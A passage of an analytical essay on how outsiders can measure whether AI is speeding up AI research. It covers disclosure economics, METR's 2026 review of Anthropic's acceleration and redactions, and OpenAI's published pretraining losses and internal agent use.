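| | True growth in compute | True gain from compute | True gain from methods | Total gain | Gain outsiders credit to methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 4.5-fold | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
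| More compute, same methods | 9-fold | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Less compute, faster methods | 2.25-fold | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

In the second row, outsiders conclude that methods are improving 39% faster than usual, although the pace of improvement hasn't changed. In the third row, they miss a real 39% speedup. This could happen if a company moved chips from its largest training run to experiments or customers.

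Neither mistake changes the measured pace of model progress. The models in the second row did improve about 21% faster, and outsiders are wrong only about the cause. Hidden compute is therefore a more serious problem for judging whether AI is speeding up research than for judging whether models are improving faster.

Outsiders also have to estimate k, which requires models of several sizes that share a recipe and have known training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's downloadable Llama models. Depending on the family, methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 4, 5 or 20 a year. With statistical uncertainty included, the range was 1 to 50. Nobody outside the closed developers knows whether those developers' models respond to compute in the same way.

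Publishing exact compute figures would not fully solve the problem, because some methods save more in larger training runs. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two such changes could account for 88% of the efficiency gains it estimated for 2017 to 2023. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, known as Chinchilla scaling. A developer that trains a bigger model with the same methods gets more out of them, and the subtraction includes that extra benefit in new algorithmic progress. The 88% is an extrapolation and predates most of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, but it shows that the effects of compute and methods are harder to separate than the equation implies.

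### What silence implies

If a company publishes no figure, outsiders may still infer something from its silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller with a closed box that could hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. A seller who promises nothing presumably has an empty box. A seller with any apples therefore does best to give the exact number.

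Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can conceal facts but not falsify them. The customer's best policy is "extreme skepticism" about anything missing, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling, which Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the rest average 2.9, so any of them above 2.9 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of those still withholding falls to 2.45, and the process continues down to 2.0.

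For AI companies that want to impress investors, the argument implies that a silent company has not accelerated at all. But the argument holds only if outsiders can check the companies' claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A company's claim that AI makes its staff four times more productive is closer to the doctor's.

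The argument also requires disclosure to be free. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia removed that assumption in 1983, in a model that Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises. If publishing has a cost, such as helping competitors, a firm speaks only if its news is better than what outsiders would infer from silence by more than that cost. Silence becomes ambiguous, because the news might be bad, or it might be good but not good enough to justify the cost. If outsiders care only about the average, a firm exactly at the threshold T satisfies

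T − cost = average of all values below T

Suppose companies' accelerations are spread evenly between 1 and 3, and the harm from publishing is measured in the same units, so that a harm of 0.3 hurts a company as much as if investors lowered their estimate of its acceleration by 0.3. Companies below the threshold T stay silent, and their average acceleration is (1 + T) / 2, so the threshold is 1 + 2 × harm. With a harm of 0.3, every company above 1.6 publishes and the silent ones average 1.3. With a harm of 0.6, the threshold is 2.2, so a company that has doubled its pace stays silent, and the silent ones average 1.6. Once the harm reaches 1, no company publishes and silence carries no information.

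In Verrecchia's basic model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount, whatever its news. In AI research, the most informative figure may also be the most damaging to reveal, because a larger gain gives competitors more reason to look for the method and regulators more reason to intervene. The fastest company may therefore stay silent, along with the slowest.

For example, suppose that six of ten companies have not accelerated, three have doubled their pace and one has tripled it. Publishing harms each of the first nine as much as a drop of 0.2 in outsiders' estimate of its acceleration would, and harms the fastest as much as a drop of 2. The three that have doubled their pace publish, and the other seven stay silent. Outsiders who know all this estimate the average acceleration of the silent companies at about 1.3 (9 ÷ 7). The fastest company prefers that estimate to publishing, which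 would leave it with the equivalent of only 3 − 2 = 1. The average is correct, but it doesn't match any of the seven companies. Economists have found similar results in more general models. Smith cites 1990 work by Alfred Wagenhofer in which firms disclose only moderately good news.

A company may also be silent because it has no figure. In a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, which Smith also explains, outsiders can't distinguish firms with bad news from firms with no news. If half of the companies spread between 1 and 3 had never measured their acceleration, those that had measured it and found less than about 1.8 could stay silent and be mistaken for companies that hadn't, even if publishing had no other downside. Frontier developers follow their benchmark scores closely, so ignorance is a poor explanation for withholding them. Ignorance is a more believable explanation for silence about the share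 of acceleration that AI causes, which is much harder to measure.

Which facts a company withholds depends partly on how rivals are likely to react. Smith distinguishes good news that makes competitors cut back from good news that makes them invest more. A company gains by publishing the first kind, such as evidence of a lead that looks too large to close, and may lose by publishing the second, such as proof that a cheap new method works. This suggests that companies will advertise overall results but keep quiet about where the gains came from, which matches the industry's practice of publishing benchmark scores with every release but not the compute or methods behind them.

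Disclosure can also do a firm less harm as the information ages, which Zhu gives as a possible reason why firms report late instead of never. Google waited more than a year to announce AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, which is consistent with this. AI R&D acceleration could shorten or lengthen the delay. If competitors rediscover methods sooner, secrets lose their value faster and the delay should shrink, which would make public estimates of acceleration too high. But if each month of lead is worth more, companies have reason to keep their methods secret for longer. At Anthropic, the gap between internal and public models narrowed during 2026, but the company's November pause in general releases will widen it again if internal models keep improving.

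## What METR saw at Anthropic and could not publish

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine much of the evidence that outsiders normally lack. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. On the same day METR published a review of Anthropic's August risk report, after reading both the public and private versions. Readers can therefore compare what Anthropic told the public about its acceleration with what its staff had written privately.

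### How METR did the work

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work was equivalent to that of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list of what it received, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results.

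Accounts differ on whether METR could use the unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) described METR's access as "employee-like", which might suggest that it could. Lorica writes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models, which could still mean limited use. But METR's list includes benchmark scores for internal models, not use of the models, and Brinsa states that METR neither requested nor received permission to try them. METR therefore judged these models from Anthropic's records and what Anthropic's staff told it, without running its own tests.

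Anthropic also kept some control over the inquiry. Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic models advance 1.9 times faster in tests* that the company refused some requests for data. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. That split has little bearing on the estimate of acceleration, but Anthropic could drop a more important check in the same way.

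METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Some critics doubted METR's independence before it published anything. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at will. METR partly concedes the point about access, warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. But it criticised them anyway,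 along with Anthropic's wording in August, so it evidently did not write only what Anthropic wanted to read.

### The estimate of acceleration

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work. AP described the finding more broadly, saying Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

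METR used redacted evidence as well as the published scores to reach its judgement. The table shows that judgement beside the estimates that Bot Mutiny lists from the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index.

| Basis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
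| AECI scores, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

In one year, Anthropic made 1.9 times as much progress as it would have at its earlier rate. The confidence interval around that figure understates the uncertainty because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the effect of the choice of models.

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from a more basic problem. Nobody knows how far apart tasks are in difficulty. Suppose Anthropic's models learn to solve ten more tasks in one year and another ten in the next. Progress was steady if difficulty rises evenly from task to task, but the pace of progress doubled if each of the later tasks is twice as big a step as each of the earlier ones. The models solve the same tasks in both cases, so the scores alone can't show which is true, and METR found that most of the alternative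 assumptions fit the data about equally well.

METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic's competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison. The first explanation would mean 1.9 is too high, while the second would give less reason to doubt it.

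Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025. The yearly gain on its own chart rose from 15.5 points to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. If its normal pace had been 18 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.6. Anthropic's models also now score near the top of many of its benchmarks, so the index depends increasingly on the few that remain hard, which is another source of error.

The public evidence suggests that Anthropic has accelerated, most likely by 50% to 100%. Readers who estimate a larger acceleration are relying mainly on METR's judgement of unpublished material.

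### How unreleased models change the trend

The scores for unreleased models point to a lasting change in the pace of progress, though Mowshowitz notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos.

An example with invented numbers shows why the unreleased models matter. Suppose a company's scores rose by 15 points a year until October 2025. In one scenario, they keep that pace but also jump by 8 points in February 2026. In the other, the pace doubles to 30 points a year and stays there.

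| Points gained | Single jump | Lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 13 | 10 |
| February to October 2026 | 10 | 20 |
| Whole year | 23 | 30 |

Just after the jump, the company that will slow down again looks faster than the other. Observers can tell them apart only in the following months, when the newest models are usually internal. An outsider who is two months behind misses a quarter of the eight months that matter.

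At Anthropic, the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The company had given the lower figure in the system card (a published account of tests) for one of its Haiku models. Progress beyond the old pace therefore rose from about 0.7 to about 0.9, so the earlier figure missed a little over a fifth of the extra progress.

A disclosure lag alone could produce an error of that size. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 in October 2025 and public models ran two months behind, their gain over the next year would include two months at the old rate and ten at the new one. The apparent acceleration would be (2 + 10 × 1.9) / 12 = 1.75. The match is only suggestive, because the two published estimates came from different dates and sets of models, and the second used more months of data.

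The internal scores therefore support the claim that secrecy makes acceleration look smaller, but the effect on the headline number is modest. The choice of how to space the tasks affects that number several times as much.

### How much AI contributed

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders could not have established this without the compute figures, which METR had seen.

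METR is much less sure how much of the rest came from AI. It guesses that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of coding before, and that with AI the staff now tested many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa.

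The 80% refers to the increase in pace, not to Anthropic's total progress. If models are improving at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Progress is then about 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2).

AI was still mostly helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

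Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, used the report's headline figure to estimate that individual researchers must be working perhaps ten times faster. The estimate is that high because researchers also have to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, a factor of 12, in informal polls.

This inference is very sensitive to METR's headline figure for overall acceleration. In a simple model, better methods supply half of all progress, and labour and experiment compute count equally in finding them. If AI causes 80% of the acceleration, an overall figure of 2 requires researchers' labour to be about 7 times as productive. An overall figure of 1.3 requires it to be about twice as productive, and a figure of 3 about 18 times. METR would not have been surprised by any of these overall figures,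 so its published conclusions are compatible with researchers being anywhere from about 2 to about 18 times as productive.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed information. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

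METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Walker adds detailed estimates of AI's contribution to building models.

The redactions make some of METR's conclusions much harder to check than others. Readers can at least argue about the pace of progress, because the AECI chart is public. But as Cotra notes, METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI are missing. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so a reader who suspects that a chip shortage will soon slow Anthropic down can't see whether METR's reasoning addresses it.

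Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended them in a post that Brinsa quotes from AP's coverage. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. But he considered the redacted details commercially sensitive because competitors could use them to speed up their own research.

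The argument is convincing for some of the missing categories. A rival that learned which bottleneck Anthropic had just removed would know where to put its own engineers, and one that saw forecasts of a future model's results could work out when to expect the model and what to prepare against. But competitors would learn little from a single company-wide estimate of algorithmic progress that they can't already infer from METR's headline. The same is true of a single figure for AI's contribution, and METR was able to publish its own rough guess of 80%.

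METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and wrote that they left the public relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get an assessment at all. He supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

Mowshowitz also reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. METR's own description is more guarded, saying that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to put it together. Publishing everything might therefore have answered sceptics' existing arguments but also given them new ones.

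### The February risk report

METR had already reviewed an earlier account of automated research at Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but judged that the public evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it.

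The case depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees about what the model could do. METR criticised the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. With so few people, even a unanimous result would have been weak evidence. If 17% of all staff believed that a model could do a researcher's job, about one in twenty random samples of 16 would still include nobody who believed it.

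METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, and so passed over the possibility that AI might speed research up substantially long before it could do that. This objection became more important later in the year.

If METR had had only the report to go on, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. METR accepted it because its own tests of Opus 4.6 had since indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating one of those fields.

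METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that in February, too, Anthropic relied substantially on non-public material, including internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right not to publish this material. In this case, secrecy made a sound conclusion look poorly supported, but METR identified no acceleration that it concealed.

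### The August risk report in public and in private

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. The report covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, partly because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

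Anthropic now addressed partial speedups directly. According to the public report, AI had sped up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) explains that the baseline was the speed of the work without AI.

The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

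The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a threshold. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects its models' overall capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

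Anthropic's public position moved closer to METR's over the autumn. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

| When in 2026 | Source | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research significantly faster because of AI, but not by a factor of 2 |
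| August | Private version | Just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but plausibly above 2 |
| Late September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 |
| Early November | Share offering document | Anthropic may soon meet its threshold of a doubling |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About 2 |

Anthropic's August wording concerns how much AI speeds up research, while METR's headline covers acceleration from every cause. If AI alone sped up research by a factor of about 1.67, Anthropic's sentence could still be literally true in October, even if the overall pace had doubled.

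Cotra's conclusion about the threshold isn't certain either. The policy compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate of the earlier era, but METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest sustained rate was 10% above that average, METR's figure of 1.9 becomes 1.73. On the other hand, AI was already helping somewhat with research in 2025, so the earlier period may not fairly represent progress without AI.

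The word "research" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to individual researchers' output or to model progress. Kwa (2026) estimated in July that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, though some people at METR dispute this. If Kwa is right, "not yet by a factor of 2" could still be true of model progress, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it to refer to individual researchers.

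### Secrecy or caution

The public wording in August understated the speedup Anthropic believed it had, but probably by only a few tenths. A reader told that research was "significantly faster" but not twice as fast might reasonably have guessed 1.5 times. Anthropic's central estimate was almost 2, but it suspected this was somewhat high, so its best guess may have been nearer 1.8 or 1.9.

The public wording distorted Anthropic's uncertainty more than its central estimate. If Anthropic's best guess were 1.85, with a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 31%. With a best guess of 1.97 and the same standard error, it would be 46%. "Not yet" describes such odds poorly, particularly when a safety threshold is set at exactly 2.

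Competition doesn't explain the wording very well. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that Anthropic's estimate is "just below 2" instead of "less than 2", because neither phrase indicates which methods worked. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's review in November, but it let METR publish the private sentence about exceeding 2. That sentence was probably never very useful to competitors, though it may have become less sensitive in twelve weeks.

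Caution explains it better. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, and a company cannot easily retract an announcement that it has passed a safety threshold. But caution also served Anthropic's interests, because declaring the threshold crossed would invite pressure to slow down. The available evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic's reluctance was honest or came from a wish to avoid that pressure. Its interest in impressing investors would instead have encouraged it to claim a larger speedup.

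The indicators behind the private estimate, however, could show competitors where Anthropic's gains came from, so commercial secrecy is a believable reason to withhold them. Withholding them made the cautious wording more harmful, because readers without the indicators could not tell how close to 2 the estimate was.

They might have found out earlier if someone had commissioned an outside review in August. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request one but had not when Mowshowitz wrote about the report. METR's review appeared 83 days after Anthropic published the report and 113 days after the date of the models it covered.

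### Forecasts that were too low

METR's estimate surprised many people who follow AI closely. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thought it implied much faster progress than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid automation.

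Secrecy explains part of these errors, since the forecasters could not see the internal models that raised the estimate. But Anthropic had already published figures of about 1.7 and at least 1.5. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, and argues that people inside the companies had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to rapid progress. Outsiders could reasonably discount such statements, because they could not check them and the companies had something to sell. METR's main contribution was to give outsiders a reason to believe numbers that were already partly public.

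It is also too early to be very confident that the lower forecasts are wrong. If the true acceleration were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI would be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.23, which is within Greenblatt's range.

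## What OpenAI's published internal measurements revealed

OpenAI published internal measurements in the autumn of 2026. On 6 September and 18 November it described how its researchers use AI agents, and on 22 November it gave the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Before then, outsiders had to guess at nearly all of this.

### Thirteen models on one scale

The loss figures are log-perplexities on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. Outsiders already knew that OpenAI measured its models this way, because the GPT-4 technical report included a graph of such losses in 2023. Weights & Biases explains in an account of GPT-4.5's training that OpenAI had come to prefer these losses to public benchmarks, because benchmark questions often appear in training data. But outsiders did not have the values for later models. Pachocki published them because he judged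 agreement on shared safety measures to be more urgent than keeping the values from competitors.

The first two columns below follow the list in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third converts each figure into the average probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the actual next token.

| | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
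|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

These small differences multiply over a long text. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the average token 1.16 times as likely and an exact passage of 100 tokens about three million times as likely (e¹⁵).

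Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the losses against the models' release dates and, leaving out an unreleased internal model, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. METR now puts this ratio at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

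The range is wide because the earlier slope is close to zero. With the later slope fixed at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of four and one of 0.0156 would give ten, so a difference of about 0.02 a year in the estimate of the old trend is enough to change the result from fourfold to tenfold. The size of the recent fall is a more robust finding than the ratio. At the new rate, log-perplexity falls by about 0.12 in nine months, whereas the earlier line falls by less than 0.09 over the whole period from GPT-3.5 to the break.

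### What secrecy had hidden before 2026

GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, about as much as METR's earlier line falls in more than three years. Nearly all of the progress before the break had therefore happened by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though they were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was an exception, and he attributes its lower loss to its size. OpenAI didn't release another model at that level until GPT-5.5, 14 months later.

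The models available to customers kept improving in those years. Epoch AI's capabilities index scores GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5.2 at 153, a gain of 27 points, compared with 20 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Most of the 27-point gain must have come from reinforcement learning, reasoning and other work done after pretraining. An outsider who watched only the index might have assumed that pretraining was improving too.

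Secrecy therefore hid disappointing progress until 2026, when it began to hide an acceleration. If OpenAI had published the same chart in December 2025, readers would have had good reason to lower their estimates of its progress in pretraining. OpenAI published it only after the curve had turned sharply down. The economics of disclosure predicts this timing for a company that wants to impress investors, but the timing also fits Pachocki's explanation, since shared safety limits are needed more urgently when progress is fast.

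The stall was partly known outside OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. But outsiders who believed this relied on industry reports and inference, and had no series of measurements to check them against.

### Objections to the curve

OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out code is small. Random error is less of a problem than the sample size suggests, because all 13 models predict the same text, so an unusually easy file helps all of them. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI deliberately keeps such data out of training, so newer models are unlikely to have memorised it.

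A change in how OpenAI's models split text is harder to dismiss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), and GPT-4o introduced another with a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens for the same text, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If the new tokenizer divided a file into 950 tokens where the old one needed 1,000, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91 and appear worse.

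Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the chart understates progress between GPT-4 and its successors. A correction of 0.05 would add very roughly 0.015 a year to the earlier slope and reduce METR's ratio from seven to a little over four. The break in 2026 would remain unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again around then.

Release dates introduce a different error because they show when the public got a model, while the pace of research depends on when OpenAI trained it. Suppose OpenAI releases two models six months apart, the older one nine months after pretraining ended and the newer one three months after. The two training runs then ended a year apart, so a slope based on release dates is twice the true one. A shorter delay between training and release could therefore steepen the curve after February 2026, and a longer delay could flatten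 it. Several releases can also share one pretrained model, which spreads a single result over many months and makes a flat period look longer than it was in the underlying research.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible. Ord also pointed out that developers have trained recent models with more focus on code. A model trained on more code will get better at predicting code, even if it improves much less at everything else.

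Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided measuring loss on a fixed text for a similar reason. They trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss isn't a fair test when the training data differ. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their runs were tiny by commercial standards, but if the same holds at OpenAI, most of its progress in pretraining comes from changes in the data, which make loss on a fixed text hard to interpret.

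Ivanov gives the best reply to Ord in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He measured the log-perplexity of the base models behind 19 downloadable reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, after adjusting for their tokenizers. Results on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and his findings changed little depending on which he used. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it, because Ivanov combined three datasets for each kind of text, and the correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker. OpenAI's test is closer to a single dataset, since it draws on one company's code.

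None of these objections convincingly explains the whole change in slope. Training on more code and faster releases could together explain part of it, so a fivefold change is about as believable as a sevenfold one.

### No matching break in capability

Even a perfectly measured loss would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, as the flat years in OpenAI's own data show. Ivanov estimated that, among his 19 models, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year at a *fixed* log-perplexity. The best downloadable reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would not have appeared on a chart like OpenAI's. He warns that the proportion may differ for closed models.

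The omission also makes the 2026 break difficult to interpret, because the capability indexes show no corresponding change. Techkoll reports that METR found none in either Epoch AI's index or METR's own, which Kinniment and colleagues base on tests of public models. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI gained 10.6 points between o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 a year later, then 7.8 points in the seven months to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. The pace rose by about 25%, but the uncertainty in each score is large enough to account for that increase.

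On 5 December, Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggested an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Both indexes let models write at length, so OpenAI could raise its scores while its loss stayed the same by teaching models to reason longer and more effectively.

A steady total could hide such a change. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI's models gain 14 points a year. At first, 12 of these come from better reasoning and two from better pretraining, but later three come from reasoning and 11 from pretraining. Pretraining then contributes more than five times as much as before, but the models still improve at the same rate. METR presents its explanation only as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its research reports.

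If it is right, the loss figures show a change in the source of OpenAI's progress more clearly than a change in its pace. A sevenfold break in one ingredient can't be treated as a sevenfold acceleration of AI R&D, or even as a doubling. The indexes may still be missing something. Pachocki links the model at 0.76 to groundbreaking mathematics, and a standard benchmark can't measure whether a model solves problems that nobody had solved before. Epoch AI's July scores also predate OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

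OpenAI may instead have had its main acceleration much earlier. Epoch AI finds that the best models advanced by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had its own, of similar size, only in late 2025. Agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration, and they may not have caused Anthropic's either, if Anthropic was just slower to apply reinforcement learning at scale. This would undercut METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, though METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked.

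### A backlog of old research

Even the fall in loss may reflect delayed progress rather than faster research in 2026, and gw argues that METR should have treated this as its default explanation. In March, close to the break, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described a model known as Spud as the result of two years of research coming together at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied two years of ordinary human discoveries together, and then used computing power that it previously couldn't use well. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for another large training run if, as outside estimates suggest, one takes three to four months.

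GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of 0.91 in March 2023, and OpenAI had a model at about 0.76 by the autumn of 2026, an average fall of about 0.04 a year. A company that made discoveries at a constant rate but couldn't use them until 2026 would produce the same flat line and sudden drop.

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December in reply to Pachocki, partly tests whether OpenAI was catching up. According to Techkoll, METR's reading is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because it had kept falling beforehand while OpenAI's was fairly flat. One would expect this difference if much of OpenAI's break was catching up. But Anthropic's apparent speed-up without a comparable stall suggests that catching up isn't the whole explanation. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

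Pachocki's forecast is also consistent with gw's account. According to Lorica, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. He would have had little reason to place such a burst in the future if he thought AI had already produced one in 2026. AI could still have helped in smaller ways, such as finding the faults that had held back earlier runs. The losses of OpenAI's next few models should help to separate the two explanations, because a backlog runs out while a faster research process keeps producing discoveries.

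### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's two posts on its researchers deal more directly with what AI contributes. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff were using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were writing code faster and running more experiments.

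The sequel of 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled *The jagged frontier*, sorts the evidence into inputs, process and outputs. In the two posts OpenAI reported how much agents work, how much they cost and how often they succeed:

- Agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday.
- The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers ran up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents.
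- Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, compared with 23% in March.

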